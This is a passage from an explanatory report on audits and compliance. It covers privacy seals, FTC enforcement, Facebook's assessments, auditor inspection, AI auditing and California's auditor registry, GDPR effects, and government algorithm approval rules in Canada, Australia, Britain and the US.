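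Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The gap remained after Edelman accounted for popularity and looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. One certified company made advertising software that could reinstall itself disguised as a printer driver.

This is the same adverse selection that Lenox described in trade associations. All of TRUSTe's first members in 1998 later passed SiteAdvisor's tests. By January 2006, 3.4% of all its members were sites that failed them. Edelman had no test results from the 1990s and had to assume that sites had not changed since, so the trend is less certain than the comparison.

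TRUSTe rarely took a seal away. Edelman reports two revocations in ten years, and 3,416 complaints since January 2003 that led to no required changes. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the criticism, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something before certification.

Both sides could be right because they were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules mainly required sites to disclose how they used personal information. The rules did not limit how much email a site sent or forbid spyware in its downloads. A site could therefore follow them and still do things that most visitors would expect a "trust" seal to rule out.

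A competing seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but it required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and evaluated applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample failed SiteAdvisor's tests. The sample is too small to prove that the seal identified better companies, but BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem while charging similar fees. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed to new applicants. A certifier can stay honest while taking money from its clients, but if it is careful, it may lose the market to a faster competitor.

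#### The 2014 case against TRUSTe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, eventually took action against TRUSTe. TRUSTe had told the public that it re-examined every certified company each year, but the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a commercial company in 2008.

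TRUSTe settled in November 2014 and agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March, which also banned further false statements about certification. Each future breach could cost TRUSTe up to $16,000, a much better deterrent than the original payment.

No law required TRUSTe to re-examine anyone every year. The FTC could act because TRUSTe had claimed to do so. This kind of statutory backing punishes an auditor for lying about its work but leaves it free to promise very little. If TRUSTe had advertised a single check with no follow-up, the FTC would have had no case over the missed annual checks.

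### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's audits had much stronger legal backing. A 2012 FTC order required the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained the assessments through a freedom of information request. The accounting firm PwC prepared the one for 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (EPIC, 2018).

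The assessment covered the period to February 2017. According to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected Facebook users' data from 2014 to 2016. The data eventually covered 87 million people. Facebook had known about the misuse since 2015, but 9to5Mac reported that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC or was required to.

Facebook designed the programme that PwC assessed. Correspondence from the 2013 assessment, released to EPIC (2018), describes nine "assertions" about privacy, supported by 61 controls. An assessor can confirm that all 61 controls work as described and still miss a leak that none of them covers. For example, a company might carefully check which apps can collect data but have no way to tell whether an app's owner later sells it.

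PwC may have been too lenient, checked the wrong things or lacked the facts. The public version of its report is too heavily redacted to tell. The legal duty to hire an assessor did not ensure that the assessor examined the practices that caused harm. The order would have worked better if it had also required Facebook to tell PwC about every known misuse of data, and PwC to trace where a sample of that data went.

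### Inspecting the auditors

US public companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the internal control audits described earlier, put those auditors under a non-profit oversight board that inspects their work. Duflo and colleagues note that the board also decides who may audit, conducts investigations and sets fines. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

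The board inspects foreign audit firms whose clients sell shares in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared the foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

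DeFond and Lennox studied how audit firms respond to inspections in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm responded by failing more clients' controls, including those of clients whose accounts did contain errors. Its fees also rose, which fits with auditors doing more work. This is some evidence that nervous auditors weren't issuing more warnings simply to protect themselves.

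Inspection therefore seems to improve audits even when the client still pays. Like the colleges' visits in Gujarat, it gives auditors a reason to worry about someone other than the client. It depends on a body that can bar an auditor from the market.

### Access, standards and fees in AI auditing

AI auditing has most of these problems. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, and leading AI developers promised the White House in 2023 that outsiders would test their systems. But AI auditors have no settled standard to measure against, comparable to Gujarat's limit of 150 milligrams.

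Kim and colleagues list missing standards and a shortage of trained and accredited auditors among the main gaps in existing methods. Without a standard, the auditor and the client have to agree on what counts as passing. Suppose a developer hires an auditor to test whether its model refuses to help people make a chemical weapon, and the auditor finds that it refuses 97% of the time. That might be an excellent result or a disastrous one, depending on how easily a determined person can try again. The auditor has to decide which, and wanting to be hired again next year gives it a reason to favor the developer.

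An outside team may also lack access to the data it needs. Kim and colleagues try to deal with this by giving outside assessors a set of questions for everyone involved, from senior managers to the people the system affects. The assessors then compare the answers, along with evidence such as data and test results, with a table of good practice. The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems in both. But both organisations were cooperating, and a developer with something to hide could coach its staff or leave out unfavourable test results.

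Kim and colleagues' method covers both the process of building a system and the results it produces, which is sensible given that Responsible Care's certifiers concentrated on process. AI auditors have often made the opposite mistake. According to earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite, they have concentrated on a model's outputs and paid too little attention to the organisation around it, which is one reason audits rarely lead to accountability. A good test result is weak evidence of what the developer will do when it next updates the model.

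Re-checking an AI audit should in some ways be easier than re-checking a factory audit. A factory's smoke changes from hour to hour, but a second team can run the same questions through the same version of a model, provided the developer preserves that version and gives the team the same access as the first. The team would also need to confirm that customers used that version, because a developer could give its auditors an unusually cautious one. Gujarat's factories could have misled their auditors in a similar way, since they knew when the auditors were coming and could have switched on their pollution equipment for the day.

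Letting companies pay their own auditors may cause more trouble in AI than in Gujarat, because so few companies train the most capable models. An auditor that earns equal fees from five of them loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, and the other four may notice why. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with an independent body assigning the auditors. Assigning each developer a new auditor every year would waste a lot of effort, since auditors need time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits for the same reason.

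Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance" to "audit" partly because "audit" sounds punitive, and they want a process that is constructive and potentially voluntary. A developer that wants to find its own mistakes may well learn more from a friendly assessor. But in Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution were those facing the greatest risk of punishment, so a friendly process is a poor substitute for the threat of punishment when a developer would rather not know about its mistakes.

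### California's 2029 registry of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may check AI systems. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems and models. Assembly Bill 1405 covers individual auditors and audit firms. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a state agency must set up an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit".

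Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law. For example, California requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, so an auditor might check whether a developer has a working procedure for spotting and reporting them. That audit would not necessarily test whether the model itself is dangerous. If auditors read the definition narrowly, they could repeat Responsible Care's mistake and certify good procedures around an unsafe product.

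StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) adds that AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. It refers to California's "new audit requirements", but the requirements it describes apply to auditors. As the two outlets describe them, neither law requires developers to commission an audit. A developer could therefore avoid registered auditors by not having a covered audit, unless another law requires one.

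Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent outside audit every year. California's laws would be more useful alongside a similar requirement, because the state would then control the quality of audits that companies could not refuse.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed both California bills. It argued that the state was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies facing different requirements in different places. This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that would have to pay for several overlapping audits. A registry cannot make up for missing standards, because even a qualified and honest auditor needs to know what counts as a failure. But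 auditors are already selling their services, and waiting for an international standard would leave clients to set the terms of their audits.

OpenAI supported both laws. It also called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, which would go well beyond regulating auditors.

Gujarat's auditors also had to hold certificates, yet many reported illegal pollution as legal while nobody repeated their measurements. California's registry will have the same problem in 2029 unless someone repeats a random sample of the audits, because the state can hardly remove a dishonest auditor whose reports all look fine.

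## Privacy promises and the regulators who could enforce them

The FTC could act against TRUSTe only because TRUSTe had told the public that it re-examined its clients every year. American regulators policed much of online privacy in the same way, by holding companies to their public promises. When commercial websites spread in the 1990s, the United States had privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as credit reports, but no general privacy law. However, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that broke its published privacy policy was arguably deceiving its customers, and the FTC could take it to court.

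But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acknowledged in *Privacy Online* (2000), a report to Congress, that it generally could not require a company to publish a privacy policy or decide what the policy should say, except on websites for children. The FTC can act against unfair practices even if a company has promised nothing, but it then has to show substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid, which is difficult when the harm is that a stranger knows what someone has been reading.

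### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose an online shop can earn $5 million a year by selling its customers' data. A clear promise never to sell the data would attract cautious shoppers and bring in an extra $1 million. If the shop makes that promise and breaks it, it faces a 30% chance of losing $20 million in penalties and business. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Policy | From data sales | From cautious shoppers | Expected loss if caught | Total |
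|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear promise, kept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear promise, broken | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| "We may share data with selected partners" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Deception law works here, because a shop that has made the clear promise is better off keeping it. But the shop does best by writing the vague policy and selling the data legally. A heavier penalty would not change that, because only a shop that makes the clear promise risks paying it. To be the better choice, the clear promise would have to bring in more than $5 million, which would take many customers who read and compare privacy policies.

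FTC staff found real policies that seemed to follow this logic. One site said it generally would not disclose personal information without permission, then listed exceptions that included business partners and sponsors. Another invited customers to get in touch if they wanted email from the company, which sounded as if nobody else would receive any. In the next sentence, it told customers to write in if they did not want email, and promised only to do its best to honour the request. Many companies also reserved the right to change their policies at any time, although the FTC warned that applying a new policy to old data might break the law.

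Thomas Leary, one of the five commissioners, warned in a statement to the Federal Trade Commission (2000) that merely mentioning privacy could make visitors think a site protected it well. If so, the vague policy would also attract some cautious shoppers, and the shop would earn even more than $5 million.

### The FTC's website surveys

The FTC initially hoped the industry would regulate itself. In March 1998 its staff examined more than 1,400 websites. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported that over 85% of the sites collected personal information. In a random sample of commercial sites, only 14% gave any notice of what they did with this information, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. One medical clinic used its site to ask visitors about their health problems and the date of their last hospital stay, but did not mention there who would see the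 answers.

The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children's data, and Congress passed one the same year. The FTC gave the industry more time on everything else. In 1999 Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found that 66% of busy sites had some kind of privacy statement. A majority of the FTC's commissioners again decided to wait.

For its 2000 survey, the FTC read the policies more closely, judging them against four principles that governments had recognised since the 1970s. Notice means telling people what a site collects and how it uses the information. Choice means letting them refuse further uses, such as marketing. Access means letting them see and correct their data, and security means protecting that data from theft or misuse.

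| Share of sites | Random sample of busy sites | Most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any privacy statement | 88% | 100% |
| Notice | 55% | 89% |
| Choice | 50% | 67% |
| Access | 43% | 83% |
| Security | 55% | 74% |
| Both notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| All four principles | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

The random sample had 335 sites and the popular group had 91. The figures for the principles exclude the few sites that collected no identifying information.

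The survey scored sites generously, giving credit for access if a site let people update an email address and for security if it said anything about security. It recorded what sites promised but did not check whether they kept those promises. The share of sites with a privacy statement rose from 14% to 88%, but this exaggerates their progress because the later sample covered only sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Among the most popular sites, the share rose from 71% to 100%.

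Seals were the industry's main answer on enforcement, but only about half of the sites that displayed one met all four principles. The newest kind of data collection was also the least visible. At 57% of sites in the random sample, outside companies, mostly advertising networks, tried to place cookies on visitors' computers. These small files let a company recognise the same browser again. Only 22% of the sites where this occurred told visitors that it might happen.

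The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law requiring commercial websites to follow all four principles. The majority thought that the best companies had made real progress but that the rest would not follow them voluntarily. Orson Swindle dissented, objecting in his statement in the Federal Trade Commission's *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace* that no numbers could ever be high enough to convince the majority that self-regulation had succeeded. He also thought the low scores for access and security reflected how hard those principles were to put into practice. He had a point about access, since the FTC's own advisory committee of 40 experts had just failed to agree on how much of their data people should be able to see.

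### After the threat of legislation faded

Congress did not pass the general law the FTC wanted, and after the attacks of September 2001 its interest in data shifted towards fighting terrorism. In the compliance test, D had fallen. Swire, who had coordinated White House privacy policy from 1999, described in *The Need for Privacy Protections* (2012) what happened next to the programmes the industry had set up while legislation looked likely.

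The Privacy Leadership Initiative planned to spend $30–40 million promoting self-regulation and lasted about two years. The Network Advertising Initiative, whose members had negotiated a code with the government, shrank to two members. Its enforcement lapsed until the FTC took an interest in online advertising again around 2008. A former insider told Swire that the advertising initiative lost its members because of the dot-com crash. That is plausible, but the crash explains less well why the initiative recovered only once the FTC was interested again.

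By Swire's account, the share of commercial sites with a privacy policy rose from 12% to 90% within three years without a general law, and most sites kept their policies. This was a real success for government pressure. The compliance test also predicts this result, because C is very low when a company can publish a policy without changing how it uses data. A law that California passed in 2003 also requires such policies.

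Swire concluded that programmes with some official role lasted better than purely private ones. One of his examples, the Safe Harbor agreement between the United States and the European Union, did last, but its record is less encouraging when examined closely.

### Safe Harbor

EU law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which put much transatlantic business at risk. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, an American company could certify to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. It also had to commit publicly to them, so that the FTC could treat a breach as deception.

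In October 2008 Chris Connolly, of the consultancy Galexia, checked every company on the official Safe Harbor list. The list had 1,597 entries, but he counted 1,109 current members after removing duplicates, lapsed members and a few irrelevant entries (Connolly, 2008, *The US Safe Harbor*). Only 348 of them met the basic requirements he tested, which mostly concerned how customers could complain. The shortest privacy policy was a single sentence claiming that the company's measures exceeded Safe Harbor's requirements.

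Connolly marked strictly, failing companies that supplied their policy only on request or sent complaints to arbitrators who could charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Even if he had passed every company he failed for those reasons, the total would have been at most 606, or 55% of current members. Failing meant that a European customer would have struggled to find out what the company had promised or to do anything about a breach, not that the company had misused anyone's data.

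Another 206 organisations claimed to be members when they were not, and more than half of these claims were over a year out of date. Outside seal programmes had vouched for 36 of the 206.

The FTC could easily have proved many of these claims false by checking the official list. Some of the worst performers, companies that certified themselves but published no policy, could be harder to pursue because, as Connolly pointed out, the FTC might have had no public promise to enforce.

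In 2009 the FTC brought six cases over false claims of Safe Harbor membership. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told the European Parliament that all six companies were small and that none faced an actual sanction. He counted 331 false claims in 2010 and 427 in 2013. The scheme had also grown, so the share of claims that were false barely changed, from about 16% in 2008 to about one in seven in 2013. More members now had a public privacy policy (over 90%), but over 30% still named no one to handle disputes.

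The FTC became more active after that. Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* describes settlements with twelve companies, including National Football League teams, over allegations that they falsely claimed to be currently certified. By the time Safe Harbor ended, the FTC had brought 39 cases under it, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*.

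In October 2015 the EU's highest court annulled the decision on which Safe Harbor rested. The case began when Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. In *Case C-362/14* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union found the decision invalid because American law let the government override the privacy principles and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge this. Companies could not have fixed either problem by keeping their promises. The court did not examine the principles to which companies self-certified.

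The judges accepted in passing that a country could rely on self-certification, provided that somebody could detect breaches and punish them in practice. Connolly's counts suggest that Safe Harbor would have had trouble meeting that condition too.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was meant to give internet users a single way to refuse tracking by advertisers. An advertising network places ads on many websites, so its cookies can record which of those sites a person visits. The industry let people opt out, but the opt-out was usually stored in another cookie, so deleting cookies erased it. Opting out also stopped targeted ads but not necessarily the tracking.

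In 2007 campaigners asked the FTC for a list modelled on Do Not Call, which lets Americans refuse telemarketing. Advertisers would have had to identify the web addresses they used for tracking, and browsers would have blocked those addresses. Two years later, the researcher Christopher Soghoian and Mozilla's Sid Stamm built a simpler tool, a Firefox add-on that sent a short signal with every page request to ask sites not to track the user. It needed no central list, but it worked only if sites chose to comply.

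The FTC endorsed the general idea of a Do Not Track signal in 2010, and the big browser makers soon began to offer one. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance pledged that its members would honour browser signals and said it expected to have a system working within nine months. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2013) reports that fourteen months later, only a handful of advertising companies responded to the signal in any way. At a Senate hearing that month, the committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said of the advertisers, "They have broken that promise." The advertisers' representative blamed Microsoft and Mozilla, while Mozilla accused advertisers of ignoring a trillion requests, according to The Next TV's *Rockefeller Hammers Online Ad Industry*.

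#### Who would have paid

A browser maker could add the setting cheaply and might attract users by doing so. The advertising networks, and the websites that relied on their ads for income, bore the cost.

Promising to honour a visitor's signal not to be tracked costs an advertising network more as more visitors send it. Suppose a network earns $100 million a year when it can track every visitor, and a visitor it cannot track is worth half as much. Honouring the signal would cost it $5 million a year if 10% of visitors sent it, and $25 million if 50% did. If it were the only network to honour the signal, it would also lose business to rivals that ignored it.

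This helps explain why the industry fought over default settings. When Microsoft turned on the Do Not Track signal by default in Internet Explorer 10, trade associations told their members that they could ignore it because users had not really chosen it. The argument was reasonable, since the industry's pledge had covered only users who made a deliberate choice. It also protected companies from the most expensive version of the promise, which was to honor the signal for everyone who left the default on.

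The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, had meanwhile set up a group of companies, campaigners and academics to agree on what the signal meant. Brookman, who edited one of its drafts, described how the group stalled. Members disagreed about whether a company that honoured the signal could still use cookies with unique identifiers, and how thoroughly it had to anonymise data. Some wanted to keep individual records for market research, and one proposal would have allowed this for up to 53 weeks. Swire thought the industry's own exceptions for research and product development were so broad that they defeated the rule.

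The group closed on 17 January 2019, and Jia (2019) explained in the notice that adoption had not proceeded. The next month Apple removed the Do Not Track signal from its Safari browser. By then the signal could even help trackers, because a company can sometimes identify a browser by its unusual combination of settings, and the University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) lists the signal among those settings. The same page cautions against blaming advertisers alone, since news sites and other publishers also depended on advertising revenue.

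California later gave legal force to Global Privacy Control, a browser setting similar to Do Not Track. Companies covered by the state's privacy law must treat it as an instruction not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, partly over its failure to act on the signal. No company ever had to pay for ignoring Do Not Track, though one settlement doesn't show how many companies comply with the California rule.

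### Privacy officers and the engineers down the hall

American privacy enforcement was feeble on paper, but Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found more encouraging practices inside companies. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. These officers described programmes that went well beyond the law's explicit requirements. They had access to senior executives, worked with product teams, and asked whether customers would feel betrayed by a new use of their data.

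The officers gave much of the credit to two features of American law. One was the vagueness of the FTC's powers. A company can comply with a detailed rule and give the matter no more thought, but nobody could be sure what the FTC would consider unfair or deceptive next year, so a cautious company had to keep asking what its customers expected. The other was the spread of state laws that required companies to notify people whose data they had lost. A breach that a company might once have kept quiet became front-page news, and privacy officers could use a competitor's latest breach to argue for a bigger budget.

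In the compliance test, notification laws raise p, and the publicity makes R matter. They work rather like the Toxics Release Inventory, which made factories publish their pollution without limiting it. The privacy officers cited the law as a reason for their companies' efforts, so their accounts are good evidence that open-ended law can produce serious effort, but not that companies would have made the same effort without it.

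These privacy officers were also the leaders, describing their own work. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, designers and lawyers at technology companies and found that little of the privacy officers' ambition had reached the people who built the products. Many engineers thought privacy meant giving users notice or keeping data secure, and they often made design decisions without talking to a privacy specialist.

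In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argues that much of the industry practises symbolic compliance. A company appoints a privacy officer, trains its staff and fills in impact assessments, then cites these as evidence that it obeys the law, regardless of what its products do. He worries that regulators and courts will accept the paperwork because it is much easier to examine than the product.

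The two accounts are compatible, because a privacy officer can sincerely build a good programme that loses its influence further down the company. Neither researcher drew a random sample of companies, so we cannot tell from their interviews which situation is more common. To find out, we would need to measure what companies do with data.

### What the EU's privacy law changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires a company that handles the personal data of people in the EU to have a legal basis, such as consent, whatever its privacy policy promises. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The shop in the earlier example could no longer avoid the risk of a penalty by writing a vague policy.

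Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They counted the outside companies, such as advertising networks and analytics firms, that each site connected its visitors to. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the number fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. The GDPR probably caused the fall, given how sharp it was and when it happened.

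By the end of 2018 the total had recovered, although websites continued to use fewer advertising companies, the kind of company that regulators had scrutinised most. Websites may have cut back because they feared fines, then relaxed when regulators issued few.

The law also helped the largest companies at first. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than big ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. This effect also faded by the end of the year, except in advertising.

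In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from a company that worked with online travel sites inside and outside the EU. They estimate that the GDPR cut the number of consumers the company could observe by 12.5%. Those who remained were easier to follow over time, probably because some people who had been deleting their cookies, and so looked like new visitors each time they returned, could now refuse tracking outright. Advertisers paid more for each remaining consumer, which made up for part of the lost revenue.

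*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data than they otherwise would have. The paper estimates that the effect on an average company was equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. Some of the data they didn't store was presumably useful, and some was the excess data that the law was meant to discourage companies from keeping, but storage records can't separate the two.

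#### Slow cases and few fines

These studies show that a decade of pledges did little to change conduct, and that binding law did change it, but less than the text of the law would suggest. Enforcement is a large part of the reason. When a company operates across the EU, the regulator in the country of its main European base usually leads the case. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland, so one national authority handles many of the most important complaints.

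Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed large fines, including €530 million on TikTok in May 2025 in a case about transfers of data to China. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States, but that was almost ten years after Max Schrems first complained about those transfers, and a company may earn a lot from a practice in that time.

In January 2025 noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, calculated from regulators' own figures that about 1.3% of cases before the EU's data protection authorities end in a fine. That figure overstates how often enforcement fails, because some of the other cases were unfounded and others ended with the company fixing the problem. A survey that noyb published a year earlier is stronger evidence of a problem. Of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, 74% thought that an inspector visiting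 an average company would find relevant violations.

In late 2025 the EU adopted deadlines, normally of 15 months, for cross-border investigations, but they do not apply until April 2027.

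## Internal approval rules for government algorithms

A privacy regulator can punish a company with a fine, but fining a government department over a risky system only moves public money between accounts. The people who write the rules also work for the same government as the people who might break them. Most governments therefore control their own algorithms through policy mandates, which outsiders cannot enforce.

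A mandate can still be powerful if someone senior can and will refuse a project. In some countries a minister has this role, while other countries assign it to no one.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has unusually clear approval rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued in 2019, requires the senior official in charge of a programme to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before an automated system starts making or supporting decisions about people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the assessment as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels.

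Under the Directive's 2023 text, systems at levels I and II need no special approval. At level III, where a decision's effects may be hard to reverse, the department's most senior official must approve the system. At level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it. At both levels, a human must make the final decision about each person. Outside experts normally review any system above level I, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings.

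The score is the weak point because the department that wants the system also answers the questions that determine it. Like the German banks that estimated their own risks, the department benefits from a low result. If a department ignores the Directive, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, can take whatever measures it thinks appropriate under Canada's financial administration law. Ministers therefore decide whether to punish a colleague's department.

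The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules cover systems developed or significantly changed since April 2020 at about 97 institutions. They do not apply to national security systems or, because of its own statute, to the Canada Revenue Agency. The agency's exclusion is an awkward gap because the Dutch benefits affair took place inside a tax agency. Departments can also ask a central review board for an exception.

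In April 2024 the public register of assessments had only 18 entries, although a new research database listed hundreds of government uses of AI, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Only 4% of the 303 automated tools that researchers had identified had a published assessment. Many of the tools did not need one because they were too old or did not affect decisions about anyone, so the 4% is not a compliance rate. But nobody outside government could tell how many assessments there should have been.

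The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a wider register of more than 400 systems at 42 institutions. Few entries mention a completed assessment, though many of the systems only help staff search or summarise documents and may not need one. Yet the register does not name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications. The government amended the Directive in June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American AI guidance to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

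Officials quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* said assessments improved when departments brought in lawyers and subject experts instead of leaving the work to IT staff. Better assessments may well have led to better systems, but no well-documented case has emerged of an assessment stopping a Canadian federal project.

Ontario, which has its own AI directive, is a discouraging example. The province plans to use facial recognition to check people's identity when they register for online services. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the ministry did not address gaps in the vendor's test reports, although it had the reports and could have acted on them.

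### Australia's national principles and the New South Wales framework

The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) is an agreement between the federal, state and territory governments. It turns eight ethics principles into suggested practices and leaves each government to write its own rules, so the framework itself gives nobody the power to refuse a project.

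Federal agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a website that checks the statements daily, lists 112 of 126 agencies as having published one. Another 11 are exempt, so only three statements are missing.

ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of the statements were hard to find or told the reader little. The ANU site also measures how much wording agencies copy from templates, and it rates the health department's statement as 0% original. Standard wording is sometimes sensible, but a statement that could describe any department doesn't tell the public how the health department uses AI.

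The federal government has also been inconsistent about central oversight. In February, the Canberra news site Region (2026) reported that the government had scrapped a promised AI advisory body. A month later, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) was still setting up an AI Review Committee, with details due mid-year.

New South Wales has gone further by making its assurance framework compulsory for state agencies since 2022. The original version exempted widely available commercial products that an agency used as sold. The exemption was reasonable for a spell-checker, but suppliers now add AI to software that agencies already own, so an agency could have acquired a risky system through a routine update. The replacement framework covers all uses of AI, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) describes a new policy that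 also makes each agency appoint an official accountable for carrying it out.

Under an earlier rule, higher-risk projects costing more than A$5 million went to an expert AI Review Committee. Under the newer framework, referral depends on what the system does. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a chatbot that helps people apply for services, which would count as high-risk and go to the committee. The committee only advises, so it cannot veto a project.

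The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined 15 AI projects at ten agencies and found that 13 had been assessed under the framework. The other two were already running when it took effect, although agencies are now supposed to assess existing systems as well. Four of the 15 had not been assessed for cyber security risks.

Thirteen out of 15 is a good result, but it covers only the projects the auditors could find. Four of the ten agencies kept registers that listed only the AI they had already assessed, so those registers would show perfect compliance no matter how many systems had skipped assessment.

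The auditors' best example is roadside cameras that use AI to detect drivers without seatbelts. The transport agency deletes images that show no offence, crops the rest, and has at least three people review each possible offence before issuing a fine. Parliament changed the law before the cameras began operating. The AI Review Committee considered the project, but the auditors attribute the safeguards to the agency, which worked with its lawyers and the state's Privacy Commissioner. The auditors describe no change that the committee made.

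Revenue NSW, which collects the state's fines, shows how risk assessments can become outdated. It automates garnishee orders, which take money from a debtor's wages or bank account. In 2021 the state's Ombudsman published legal advice that an earlier version of this system had been unlawful. Auditors later found that the agency had not revisited its risk assessments for the orders since 2023, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*. Cyber Daily quotes the auditors as saying some of the agency's assessments had incomplete risk ratings and lacked detail about safeguards.

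### Britain's public records

The British approach relies on public disclosure. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to explain what an algorithmic tool does and how it affects decisions. The benefits department's fraud model has one of these records. The standard gives no one the power to refuse a project. A department that fails to publish faces pressure from the centre of government and perhaps embarrassing questions in Parliament.

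Departments were slow to publish records. The government said in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for them, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out the plan to enforce the requirement. By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

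The article also reports that departments kept a promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool they had identified in March 2025 as covered by the standard. This is progress, and it suggests that a deadline can work when it has political attention. But the departments identified the tools themselves, and the promise did not cover the public bodies attached to the departments.

The clearest British case of a government department withdrawing an algorithm predates the standard. The Home Office had used a tool that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, partly by nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court, and in August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using it before a judge ruled. A public record would not have stopped the tool, but it might have helped the campaigners find it sooner.

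### American deadlines, waivers and reclassification

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending, issued the current American rules in April 2025. They focus on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who use them and give the public a way to appeal.

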